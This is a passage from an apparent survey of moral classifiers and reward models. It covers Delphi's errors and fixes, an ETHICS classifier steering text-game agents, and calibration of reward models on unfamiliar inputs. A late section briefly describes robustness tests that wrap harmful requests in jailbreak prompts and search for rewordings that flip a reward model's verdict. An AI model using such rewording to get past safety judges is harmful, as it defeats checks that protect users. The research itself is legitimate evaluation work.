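Delphi could miss a local custom even when the text named the country. It gave the American verdict, "it's normal", for eating with your left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean. In the earlier example of the firefighter who breaks into a building, by contrast, the judge goes wrong because the text leaves out the setting. Delphi did better on greeting people with a kiss on the cheek, which it labeled normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it returned "okay" for Qatar. Someone who had tested only France and Vietnam might have concluded that Delphi knew customs around the world.

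Drumming doesn't fit any of these categories. Delphi returned "okay" for practicing the drums at 12:00 p.m. and 12:15 p.m., but "rude" for 12:30 p.m., although the act is ordinary, the description is short, and hardly anyone thinks those fifteen minutes matter. Delphi also returned "cruel" for torturing a cat in secret but "okay" for doing it "if others don't see it". Any reasonable statement of Delphi's domain would include these inputs. Even within its domain of validity, a judge has a rate of agreement, and when that rate is about 93%, roughly one verdict in fourteen is wrong. Stating the limits more precisely would not remove such errors, and a detector of unusual text would find nothing to flag.

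### The human-rights probe

To look for prejudice systematically, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted any other answer as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105.

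About 30 of the errors were on the 494 statements about socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people, a rate of 6%, and none were on the 532 statements about gender. The overall error rate would badly mislead an organization that wanted to use Delphi in housing or welfare.

Some of the probe's statements about abuses can also be read in two ways. The expected answer to the statement that people from a given country "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled" is to disagree, since nobody should suffer this. But if someone reads it as a report about a country with a brutal government, agreeing is accurate. When the team added "should" to every statement, as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the error rate fell to 0.19%, or about 15 statements. Much of the apparent prejudice therefore depends on whether a sentence describes the world or an ideal. The remaining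 errors, on homeless people and people from North Korea among others, are harder to excuse.

Of the four categories, these statements fall partly under change of subject, because they move from everyday acts to legal rights, and partly under change of setting, because the same words call for different answers in a news report and in a declaration of rights.

### Retraining on what users typed

The team's first fix was to train on queries that users had sent to the demo. They selected 78,131 of these, some because they were frequent and many because they mentioned gender, race or another social identity. Annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The team added the roughly 200,000 resulting judgments to the Norm Bank and trained Delphi+ on the combined data.

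Errors fell from 1.3% to 0.7% on the human-rights statements and from 6% to 2% on those about socioeconomic groups. Accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed, so the improvement does not seem to have hurt performance in the original domain.

This repair widens the model's domain by training it on more of the questions people ask, and Delphi+ still answers everything. The approach is sensible, because a developer can't easily guess what the public will type. But showing annotators the model's answer probably makes them more likely to accept it, which would carry some of Delphi's mistakes into the new data. The human-rights statements also test only part of what was added. They show that Delphi+ is better on identity groups, but not how often its verdicts on users' other questions match people's judgments.

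Retraining also can't keep up with users indefinitely. Once the model handles genocide that creates jobs, someone will ask about genocide that lowers rents.

### A graph of related verdicts

The second repair, which appears only in the journal version, adds a reasoning step around Delphi. Jiang and colleagues call the result a hybrid because it combines what Delphi learned from examples with rules written by people.

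Suppose the input is "mass genocide for greater good". A language model writes paraphrases of it, and a parser splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi then gives a verdict on each of these texts. A separate model lists likely causes and effects of the act, and a program searches the list for terms connected with the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". Each rule that applies adds its own verdicts.

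The verdicts become the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins any two that contradict each other. The program then decides which verdicts to keep by maximizing

$$\sum_{i} w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the program keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it drops it, and *w*ᵢ is the verdict's weight. The second sum runs over the contradicting pairs. The constraint allows *x*ᵢⱼ to be 1 only if the program drops at least one of the two verdicts, so each resolved contradiction adds a point to the total. Delphi's verdicts on the whole act and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all others a weight of 1.

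Suppose Delphi's verdict on the original wording contradicts five other verdicts that agree with one another. Dropping it loses three points and gains five, so the program drops it. If it contradicted only two others, dropping it would lose a point overall, and the program would keep it. The final answer is the majority vote of the remaining verdicts, which is negative for "mass genocide for greater good".

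The team tested the hybrid on morally charged queries from the demo that Delphi had found difficult. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on these but fell by 2.0 points on the Norm Bank. At those rates, the hybrid gives more right answers overall only if more than about 35% of inputs resemble the difficult queries. That may have been true of the demo in its first weeks, but it would be unusual for a product. A deployer might still prefer the hybrid, because errors on serious questions, such as approving a genocide, do more damage than errors about phone manners.

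The hybrid doesn't enforce the limits of the domain either, because it always returns a verdict. But the contradictions it exposes could be used to do so. If Delphi condemns an act in two wordings and approves it in a third, that is a sign that its verdict is unreliable, and a deployer could send the case to a person. Jiang and colleagues mention that the graph can serve as the output when nobody needs a single verdict. However, they use the contradictions to choose an answer and report only how accurate the answers are, so we don't know how well contradictions would predict errors. Contradictions would be of little use where Delphi is consistently wrong, as it may be about left-handed eating.

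### Objections to predicting moral judgments at all

Talat and colleagues argue that fixing individual answers would not solve the main problem. They call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy", and most of their argument would still apply if Delphi matched its annotators 100% of the time.

Some of their objections concern limits that a careful developer could state. Delphi judges descriptions of situations, which can be ambiguous. In its comparison mode, it ranked "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than stabbing someone over one, but the first phrase could mean either that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has one. Text also leaves things out, and people respond to some dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Nobody knows what a representative sample of all moral situations would look like, so nobody can show that the Norm Bank is one.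 This last objection is right, and it counts heavily against a judge presented as covering morality in general, but much less against one presented as covering only short accounts of everyday American life, which are at least possible to sample.

Their deeper objection is that averaging opinions is the wrong way to answer a moral question. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average is often close, and a scale can confirm it, but no instrument can check a moral judgment. Majorities once defended slavery, and in parts of Europe they still hold prejudices against Roma people. A model trained on the opinions of those majorities would repeat them and still score as highly accurate. Societies have changed such views through argument and dissent, and a machine that reports the current average offers no argument for people to dispute.

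From this they conclude that morality is "not a test to be passed", so a benchmark for it rests on a mistake. They seem right that a score can't show that a model's verdicts are correct. But a score can show how often those verdicts match a particular group's, and the trouble comes from confusing the two. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* says that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. The journal version says more carefully that Delphi matches crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, but even this goes too far, because the test measured how often crowdworkers found Delphi's answers plausible.

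Talat and colleagues also worry about accountability. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgments could have defended or withdrawn them, but they have no control over what Delphi does with those judgments, and no individual holds the view that it outputs. If a system denied someone a service because of a moral prediction buried inside it, that person would have nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues would rather make machines safe the way seat belts make cars safe, without any model of ethics. This approach works well for known hazards, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that has to respond to whatever people tell it about their lives, since even declining to comment on an act can come across as a judgment.

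### The reply that Delphi only describes

In a revised version of their preprint, Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it reports what people think is wrong and does not claim that they are right. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral views in many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They reject the use of Delphi as a moral authority.

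The Delphi team also disputes the claim that conflicting judgments are a useless starting point. Moral philosophers routinely start with intuitions that contradict each other and work toward consistent principles, going back and forth between the two. John Rawls, whose work inspired Delphi's design, called the result reflective equilibrium. This is a good reply to the charge that training on diverse opinions is incoherent, but the team acknowledges that Delphi itself doesn't carry out this process.

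The comparison with a survey is weaker than it looks, because a survey reports whom it asked, what it asked them, and how their answers were divided, while Delphi returns only a judgment such as "It's wrong". The critics argue that giving a moral judgment is normative whatever its author intends, and the wording of Delphi's outputs supports their argument. An output such as "about 80% of US crowdworkers would call this wrong" would be much closer to a survey result, but producing it would require vote counts like those in *Scruples*.

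The repairs are also in tension with the claim that Delphi is purely descriptive. If the annotators really did think that homeless people lack certain rights, an accurate description of their views would include that belief, and the human-rights probe would count it as an error. The team retrained Delphi partly to remove such answers. Jiang and colleagues say their aims are mainly descriptive, with some allowance for correcting social bias. That is reasonable, but it gives Delphi+ two standards of accuracy, and a domain statement for it would have to specify where each applies.

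### Whose morality it describes

If Delphi describes somebody's morality, it should be possible to find out whose. Fraser and colleagues tried to find out by giving Delphi three questionnaires that psychologists use on people. They rewrote each item as statements that Delphi could label, then scored its answers.

On a questionnaire about the sources of moral rules, Delphi gave most weight to personal autonomy, then to religion, and least to community. Earlier research had found that younger Americans also rely mainly on autonomy. On a second questionnaire, Delphi gave most weight to care and fairness and least to loyalty to one's group. Americans who call themselves liberal tend to favor care and fairness, and crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, where much of the data comes from, lean liberal. On the third, Delphi agreed with every item that gave all people's welfare equal weight and with none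 that justified harming someone for a greater good.

Delphi rejected the general principle that harm can serve a greater good, yet it approved of genocide that creates jobs. Its answers to general questions therefore don't reliably predict its verdicts on particular acts, and a deployer shouldn't treat a questionnaire profile as a description of how Delphi will behave.

The questionnaires are also outside Delphi's domain. Their items are abstract, such as whether social acceptance is relevant to moral judgment, while the Norm Bank covers everyday situations involving things like blenders and phone calls. In early tests on part of the second questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement and disagreed with almost every direct negation, which made it impossible to tell the principles apart. The researchers therefore added milder opposing statements with words such as "sometimes" and "rarely",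 so some of the scores depend on how Delphi handles adverbs. The results match Fraser and colleagues' prediction and what we know about the annotators, but asking different groups of people to judge the same everyday acts and comparing their answers with Delphi's would give stronger evidence.

### What a disclaimer can limit

Delphi's disclaimer told people not to use its outputs as advice, but it did not limit what they could ask. A researcher who used Delphi only to study machine ethics would be following the disclaimer, but could still believe its verdict on table manners in Sri Lanka. To prevent that mistake, the website would have needed to say that Delphi predicts how US crowdworkers would judge short descriptions of everyday acts, and that its verdicts on other subjects and countries are unreliable. The papers contain most of this information, but the website gave visitors a text box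 without it.

The site's design also undermined its wording, because Delphi returned "okay" for a genocide in the same format, and with the same apparent assurance, as for mowing the lawn. Jiang and colleagues note that people tend to read intentions into model-generated text. It is hard to know how many users took the answers seriously, since a query log records only what people typed. But the queries do show that people asked about other situations even though Delphi was described as a model of everyday ones.

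The disclaimer also doesn't mention the use that the developers recommend, building Delphi into other AI systems. In one experiment, a language model wrote five possible next sentences for a story, and Delphi's scores determined which one to keep. Human raters found the resulting stories more caring and fair than those produced by other methods, and equally well written. In a second experiment, the team trained Delphi on 100 examples of hate speech and tested it as a detector. Both experiments put Delphi to a new use on a new kind of text, and the team checked the results against human judgments. Such checks can extend the domain of validity, which a warning can't do, but only to the stories and posts that the team tested.

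After the developers removed the comparison mode, nobody could use the site to ask which of two stabbings was more acceptable, whether or not they had read the disclaimer. The developers could have enforced other limits in the same way, for example by rejecting very long texts or declining to judge customs in countries where they had not tested the model. Such rules would have blocked the example about eating with the left hand but not the one about drums at 12:30.

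These limits apply only to the website. The team has since released the code and trained models. Researchers who want the Norm Bank must fill in a form that restricts it to research, but anyone who downloads Delphi itself can connect it to a product whose users will never see the disclaimer.

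## A classifier trained on ETHICS, used to steer agents in text games

When a moral classifier is built into another program, that program determines what text the classifier judges. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on ETHICS, put a classifier trained on it inside agents that play text adventure games. They call the result an elementary "artificial conscience". It reduced the harm the agents caused, but the classifier was judging game commands, which are very different from the scenarios in ETHICS. A one-word template made the commands look much like those scenarios.

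### The games and the agent

In a text adventure, the game describes a scene, the player types a command such as "open door", and the game describes what happens next. The 25 games in the experiment come from Infocom, a leading publisher of the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the places where a player can do something morally significant. Each mark records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Trespassing is rated 1, theft 2 and murder 3.

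The games' scores are a poor measure of whether an agent acts morally. When experts played through the games efficiently, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The agent has two parts. A small language model, GPT-2, reads the recent game text and suggests commands. A second network learns by playing to estimate the value of each suggestion, which is roughly how many points the agent can expect to win by picking that command in that scene. The agent then picks a command at random, strongly favoring those with high values.

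The classifier is a RoBERTa-large model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. For each suggestion, it reads the word "I", the command and a period, such as "I open door.", and returns a score for how likely the act is to be wrong. If the score is above 0.39, the agent subtracts 10 from the command's value:

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(a) > 0.39]$$

Here *c* is the scene, *a* is the command, *Q* is the learned value and *f* is the classifier's score. The term in brackets is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

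The chance that the agent picks a command is proportional to *e* raised to the command's value, so subtracting 10 makes a flagged command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. This effectively bans the command unless the classifier flags every suggestion. In that case, all the values fall by 10, the commands' relative chances stay the same, and the agent, which can't stop and ask a person, picks one as if it had no classifier.

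### What the template leaves out

In the formula, the learned value depends on both the scene and the command, but the classifier's score depends only on the command.

Putting "I" in front of a command produces a short first-person sentence like many in ETHICS. But the ETHICS writers included the facts that matter. Alizadeh and colleagues reproduce one example, "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat." A player would probably type "feed meat to dog", and the classifier's input would be "I feed meat to dog." That input never includes the game's description of the scene, where the player would learn whose dog it is and that the meat has gone bad.

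The classifier's input can omit the context that makes an action harmful, as it would for two consecutive moves in *Ballyhoo*, a game set in a circus. A guard has torn off his sunglasses to reveal a scar across both eye sockets. The agent enters "get glasses", an attempt to steal from a blind man, and then "go west", which takes it into a restricted part of the circus. The students annotated both moves as harmful to others. The classifier's input would be "I get glasses." and "I go west.", and hardly anyone would call either of those wrong.

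As with the firefighter who breaks into a building, a more accurate classifier would not solve this, because both commands are innocent in most scenes. Here, though, almost every input omits the scene.

Giving the classifier the scene as well would restore the missing facts, but the input would then be a paragraph of second-person prose about dungeons or spaceships, which looks nothing like ETHICS. The designers had to accept either an unfamiliar form or missing facts, and they chose missing facts, which are harder to notice.

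### Two meanings of "wrong"

The labels also changed meaning between the two settings. In ETHICS, "wrong" applies only to clear cases, while the games' annotations mark an act as immoral if it is bad *pro tanto*, meaning that something counts against it, even if other considerations outweigh that. To be inclusive, the students marked an act if it was morally significant under at least one of five ethical traditions, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics.

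In the spy game *Border Zone*, for example, the agent topples a street vendor's cart to slow down a man who is chasing it. Cans roll everywhere and dozens of people fall. The annotation marks this as harm of degree 2, whether or not the escape justifies it. Being rude, burning money and killing a small plant are marked as lesser harms, of degree 1. The ETHICS team would probably have labeled some of these "not wrong".

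So even a classifier that predicted the ETHICS label perfectly for every scene in the games would disagree with the games' labels fairly often, which makes the change from ETHICS to the games more than a covariate shift.

*Pro tanto* labels have the advantage of being easy to apply consistently. Two annotators who independently labeled 42 scenarios agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95% of the time. This shows that the rulebook is clear, but not that other people would judge the acts the same way.

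### A threshold fitted to the games

Before relying on the classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues measured how well it picked out immoral commands. At each step of the expert playthroughs, they generated 100 commands and checked which the annotations marked as immoral. The classifier's AUROC was 72.5%. The other ETHICS model, which scores how pleasant a scenario is, reached 59.4%, not far above guessing.

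They then chose thresholds that would wrongly flag 10% of the harmless commands in this data, which gave 0.39 for the commonsense classifier and −1.92 for the pleasantness model. At 0.39, the agent avoids some commands that the classifier rates as more likely to be fine than wrong. The more natural threshold of 0.5 would have caught fewer harmful commands. The classifier's scores evidently couldn't be read as probabilities in the new setting.

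Resetting the threshold was sensible, but it required labels from the games. The paper says that the annotations are for evaluation only and that an agent's moral knowledge should come from elsewhere, so using them to set the threshold is a small exception. Fitting a single number to so much data probably didn't inflate the results by much. The need for labels matters more for deployers, who won't have source code that students have spent six months annotating.

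The 10% figure also applies only to commands suggested along the experts' routes. The agents win less than 4% of the available points, so they spend most of their time in other situations, where the rate of false alarms could be higher or lower. (Thresholds that come with a formal guarantee, covered later, have a similar weakness.)

Even with a false positive rate of 10%, most flags are mistaken if harmful commands are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 suggested commands (2%) are harmful. The paper doesn't report how many of these the threshold catches, but a classifier with an AUROC of 72.5% would typically catch about a third of them while flagging 10% of the harmless ones. It would then flag about 66 harmful commands and 980 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

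An agent in a game can tolerate these errors because it usually has plenty of other commands to choose from. But if a company used the same classifier and threshold to suspend users, 15 out of every 16 suspensions would be mistakes.

### How much harm the classifier prevented

The main measure is the total severity of the harm the agent does to others in an episode of up to 100 actions. Each agent played all 25 games from five starting points, and the table gives averages over all these runs.

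| Agent | Harm to others per episode | Share of available points won |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| ETHICS classifier with a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| ETHICS classifier, subtracting 10 times its score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Pleasantness model with a threshold | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Perfect judge, using the games' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier reduced harm by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, with almost no loss of points. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its tables. Someone probably divided by the smaller number, since 3.13 is about 65% more than 1.90. The same mistake would explain another figure. The paper says that the pleasantness model did 34% less harm of the worst kind, such as killing a person, than the commonsense classifier, but the averages it gives are 0.040 and 0.054, a reduction of 26%.

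The text also says that the classifier reduced harm in 23 of the 25 games, but the table shows 22. Harm rose by 36% in *Cutthroats*, 11% in *Zork II* and 10% in *Seastalker*. More importantly, two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for over half of the total reduction. In *Starcross*, harm fell from 10.76 to 1.47. In the other 23 games combined, it fell by about 26%. An agent can repeat a harmful command many times in one episode, so the average may depend heavily on whether the classifier recognizes a few particular commands.

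The result for the perfect judge separates the effect of the steering method from the quality of the classifier. With correct verdicts, subtracting 10 from a command's value removes 96% of the harm, so the method works. The ETHICS classifier achieved about 41% of the possible reduction. Some of the shortfall comes from mistakes that a better model would avoid, and some comes from commands like "go west", which no classifier could judge correctly from the command alone.

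These agents were also very weak players. The experts finished every game and did far more harm in total (14.12 per playthrough), partly because some puzzles require it. A stronger agent would reach scenes that these agents rarely saw, and its classifier would have to judge different commands. *TextQuests* (2025) uses these 25 games and their annotations to test language models, so researchers can now study stronger agents on the same material.

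### Asking people who had seen the scene

The perfect judge is perfect only at predicting the students' labels. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) checked those labels against other people's opinions. They took 210 moments the students had marked and showed each one, with the 15 turns before it, to five crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers considered 81% of the moments morally significant. They agreed with the students on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, but on the exact label, which included who was affected and how seriously, only 24% of the time. The crowdworkers also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on whether an act was good or bad was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

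It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from context. The crowdworkers knew what had happened before each act, while the students labeled acts without regard to it, so we should expect some disagreement even if both groups have the same values. Either way, a 39% reduction in harm by the students' standard may be larger or smaller by the crowdworkers'. The study included only moments the students had marked, so it also can't show how many acts they missed.

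Ammanabrolu and colleagues also reran the ETHICS-steered agent, ignoring severity because the severity labels had proved unreliable. The classifier reduced harm from 2.35 to 1.48, or 37%, which is close to the original result. But when they trained the part that suggests commands on additional data, harm rose to 2.16 with the same classifier in place. They didn't test the new version without the classifier, so its suggestions may already have been more harmful. Still, changing another part of the system removed most of the apparent benefit, and a single test of the classifier would not have revealed this.

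The paper's own agent, GALAD, uses Delphi, which takes recent descriptions of the scene together with a command and estimates the probability that the act is bad. The worse Delphi rates an example, the less the model that suggests commands learns from it, so that model comes to suggest fewer harmful commands. GALAD's harm score was 1.26, which is 15% below the best result with the ETHICS classifier and 42% below the result with the same additional data. (The 25% in the paper's abstract is the reduction in harm per point of progress.) The context may well have helped, but Delphi is also much larger than the ETHICS classifier, was trained on far more data, and influenced the agent at a different stage, so the experiment can't show which of these lowered the harm score.

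### Moving other moral classifiers

More recent studies have applied moral classifiers trained on one dataset to another and found similar problems. Most of these classifiers identify which moral concerns a text expresses, such as care, fairness, loyalty or respect for authority, not whether an act is wrong. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence about ethical judges, but they show how a classifier's scores can change in a new setting.

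Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, trained classifiers on tweets and tested them on Reddit comments. The classifiers labeled almost everything "non-moral" and found only 1 to 6% of the comments that expressed each moral concern. Because most of the comments really were non-moral, the classifiers still got every label right for 64% of all comments, the same as classifiers trained on Reddit itself. A deployer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the failure.

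These classifiers missed almost all the comments about care, but when they flagged one, they were right nearly 80% of the time. Their threshold is probably too high for the new data. If so, lowering it could recover many of the missed comments.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides more direct evidence for this explanation. Reblitz-Richardson trained simple detectors of moral content on the internal activations of small language models as they processed short statements, then applied the detectors to brief stories about dilemmas. With the original thresholds, the detectors for loyalty and authority did little better than chance. Yet the detectors for every concern scored moral texts above neutral texts on the same topic more than 95% of the time, so the scores had shifted as a whole but kept their order.

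For example, suppose moral texts score around 2 in the original data and neutral ones around 0, so the threshold is 1. If moral texts in the new data score around −1 and neutral ones around −3, the detector will flag nothing. Moving the threshold to −2 separates the two groups again without retraining.

This repair works only if the classifier still ranks harmful commands above harmless ones. On the game commands, the ETHICS classifier's AUROC was 72.5%, so it often scored harmless commands as more harmful than harmful ones, and no threshold could correct that. Such ranking errors may be especially common with short texts. The detector in *Less Is Moral* (2026) has an AUROC of 91% on Reddit comments but 77% on rules from Social Chemistry, the main source of Delphi's training data, and 73% on a similar collection. The rules in both collections average about eight words. Length can't be the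 whole explanation, since the detector reaches 89% on fairly short vignettes that psychologists wrote as clear examples of each concern.

More training data of the same kind may not fix the order. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that increasing the training set for a small classifier of moral concerns from 1,000 examples to as many as 210,000 did not improve its accuracy on unseen examples from Social Chemistry. A sentiment classifier given the same increase came close to 100%. The researchers argue that morally similar situations may have no wording in common. In their data, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke weed are both labelled as matters of authority. Another possible explanation is that people disagree about such labels, which would limit any classifier's accuracy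 however much data it had.

A general language model may be a better choice than a specially trained classifier for an unfamiliar setting. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared such classifiers with GPT-4o-mini, which received only instructions. The classifiers did better on the kinds of text they had been trained on, but GPT-4o-mini did better on three of four new datasets. Training GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 examples made it worse in most comparisons on the new datasets.

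### What it takes to reset a threshold

Chen and colleagues also reset a threshold without using any labels from the new setting. Most of the concerns in one of their datasets appeared in fewer than 5% of the texts, so they flagged the 5% of texts with the highest scores for each concern. This assumes that each concern appears in about 5% of the texts. Fairness appeared in fewer than 1%, so at least four out of five flags for fairness had to be wrong, however good the scores were. The same rule would flag 5% of a collection in which nobody had done anything wrong.

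Labels avoid this problem, and controlling false alarms takes few of them. With 100 harmless commands from the new setting, a deployer can choose a threshold that flags 10 of them, and the true false-alarm rate will probably be within about 6 percentage points of 10%. Measuring how many harmful commands the threshold misses takes many more labels. If 2% of commands are harmful, collecting 100 harmful examples means labeling about 5,000 commands. Labelers also need to see the scene, or they too will call "go west" harmless.

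## Reward models tested on inputs unlike their training data

A reward model can end up scoring unfamiliar text even if no one moves it to a new setting, as researchers did with the ETHICS classifier. Developers use the reward model to train a language model, whose replies change during training. Eventually, the reward model may be scoring replies quite unlike any that people compared to produce its training data.

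Much of the evidence on how reward models perform on inputs unlike their training data comes from tasks such as summarization, which have little to do with ethics. A few newer results concern harmful requests, and they don't always agree with the other findings.

### From two scores to a confidence

The earlier formula for turning two scores into a preference has a shorter form, which uses only the difference between them:

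$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two replies score 2.0 and 0.6, the difference is 1.4 and the probability that a person would prefer the first is 80%. The verdict is the reply with the higher score, and the confidence is the larger of the two replies' probabilities, so it is never below 50%.

This formula does not measure how similar the text is to the training data. A reward model that has learned to score polite replies highly will have high confidence whenever one reply is much more polite than the other, even on a subject that its training data never covered.

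To check whether confidence matches accuracy, researchers often sort verdicts into bins by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The result is called the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 at 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero. Weighted by the number of verdicts in each group, they average to a calibration error of 6 points.

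The evidence only partly supports the expectation that reward models are well calibrated on familiar inputs and steadily worse calibrated on less familiar ones. We might expect this pattern because, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a judge is calibrated automatically when developers train it with a suitable loss on the kind of inputs it will later see, and developers do train reward models with such a loss. According to the same paper, calibration is not automatic when developers build the judge from a general-purpose language model.

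### Translated and scrambled summaries

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small open reward model on pairs of summaries from which people had already chosen the better one. The prompt was the text to be summarized. The researchers used software to translate the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

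| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so translating everything removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Almost all of the loss came from translating the summaries. If people preferred a summary for its phrasing, machine translation may have removed what they liked, so some of the loss may be due to the translation rather than the reward model.

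Translation offers only one degree of unfamiliarity, so LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the English text to varying degrees by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. When each word had a 25% chance of being changed, one sentence included "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". Lightly scrambling the summaries reduced the model's accuracy faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on normal English.

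Good calibration on gibberish doesn't make a judge useful, since one that is right half the time and always 50% confident is perfectly calibrated. But a deployer can catch such inputs with a confidence threshold. Mildly unfamiliar summaries are more dangerous because the model's accuracy falls more than its confidence. Results on the translated summaries were roughly like those on English summaries with 15% of the words changed, which puts them in the overconfident range.

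Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. The model was evidently judging the summaries largely without reference to the prompt, perhaps by their fluency. This can work for summaries, but a judge of harmful replies needs to consider the prompt, because a reply like "Yes, double it" is fine advice about a soup recipe but could be deadly advice about sleeping pills.

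This experiment bears only indirectly on ethics. It tested one model from 2023 on summarization, and choosing the better summary is a different skill from recognizing a cruel or dangerous reply. It still gives developers of ethical judges a reason to test them on slightly unfamiliar inputs as well as very strange ones.

### Newer tests on harmful requests

Reward models now score very well on standard safety tests. *ARES* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts on which a language model and its reward model both fail, and retrains the two models. The retrained reward model chose the right reply on 97.6% of the safety items in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. On one difficult subset, retraining raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 94.8%.

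A reward model's benchmark accuracy can fall when the wording of the test items changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which reply is better, such as adding typos, paraphrasing, or wrapping a harmful request in a jailbreak prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The accuracy of an ordinary reward model they trained fell from 84.6% to 75.3% on the safety items.

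Paraphrasing alone lowered this model's score by 11.8 points on the safety items, compared with 5 to 7 points on chat and reasoning. The larger drop may come from changes in meaning rather than from reward models being especially sensitive to the wording of harmful requests. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues don't guarantee that these preserve the meaning. A model trained to avoid harmful content might soften a request for a weapon recipe more than it would alter a question about sharks.

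Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Under all the alterations, its accuracy on the safety items fell by only 5.8 points, from 78.9% to 73.1%. The ordinary model's accuracy fell further, but it started higher and ended at 75.3%, so it is the better choice for a deployer who cares about correct verdicts on these items.

Researchers can also search for wordings that reverse a reward model's verdict. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives an example in which a user says they feel much better when drunk. The reward model at first prefers a reply that suggests breathing exercises to one that is glad the user enjoys drinking. After some rewording of both replies, it prefers the second. The researchers found this rewording by calculating which words affected the scores most, having GPT-4o replace them, and repeating this until the preference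 flipped. The example shows that such wordings exist, but not that users often produce them by chance. Rare weaknesses matter more in training than in ordinary use, however, because training a language model against a reward model is also a search for wordings that score well.

### Four ways to detect unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector uses the reward model's own confidence and flags pairs for which it is low:

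$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|r_1 - r_2|}}$$

This costs nothing, but it confuses unfamiliar pairs with close ones. Two equally good replies to an ordinary question should have similar scores, and the detector will flag them. (For the same reason, it might seem a good way to find contested moral cases, but the ETHICS classifiers' confidence was poor at that too.)

The energy score uses the size of the scores as well as the difference between them:

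$$E = -\log\left(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\right)$$

A high energy means both replies scored low, which the detector treats as a sign that neither resembles the replies people preferred in training. Scores of 2.0 and 0.6 give an energy of −2.2, while scores of −3.0 and −4.4 give an energy of 2.8, even though the confidence is 80% in both cases.

The energy score has a weakness when applied to reward models. It depends on the overall level of the scores for a given prompt, but training on comparisons does not determine that level, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*.

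A third approach ignores the scores and looks at the model's internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these are from the training average:

$$D = (h - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h - \mu)$$

Here *h* is the list of features for the new input, *μ* is the average list for the training data, and *Σ* records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The formula measures deviations relative to the variation in the training data. If the features are uncorrelated, a feature 5 units from its average adds 25 to the distance if its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if its standard deviation is 10. For a classifier, researchers usually compute the distance to the average of each class and take the smallest.

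Finally, a developer can train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. With *K* models, the usual measure is the standard deviation of their scores:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

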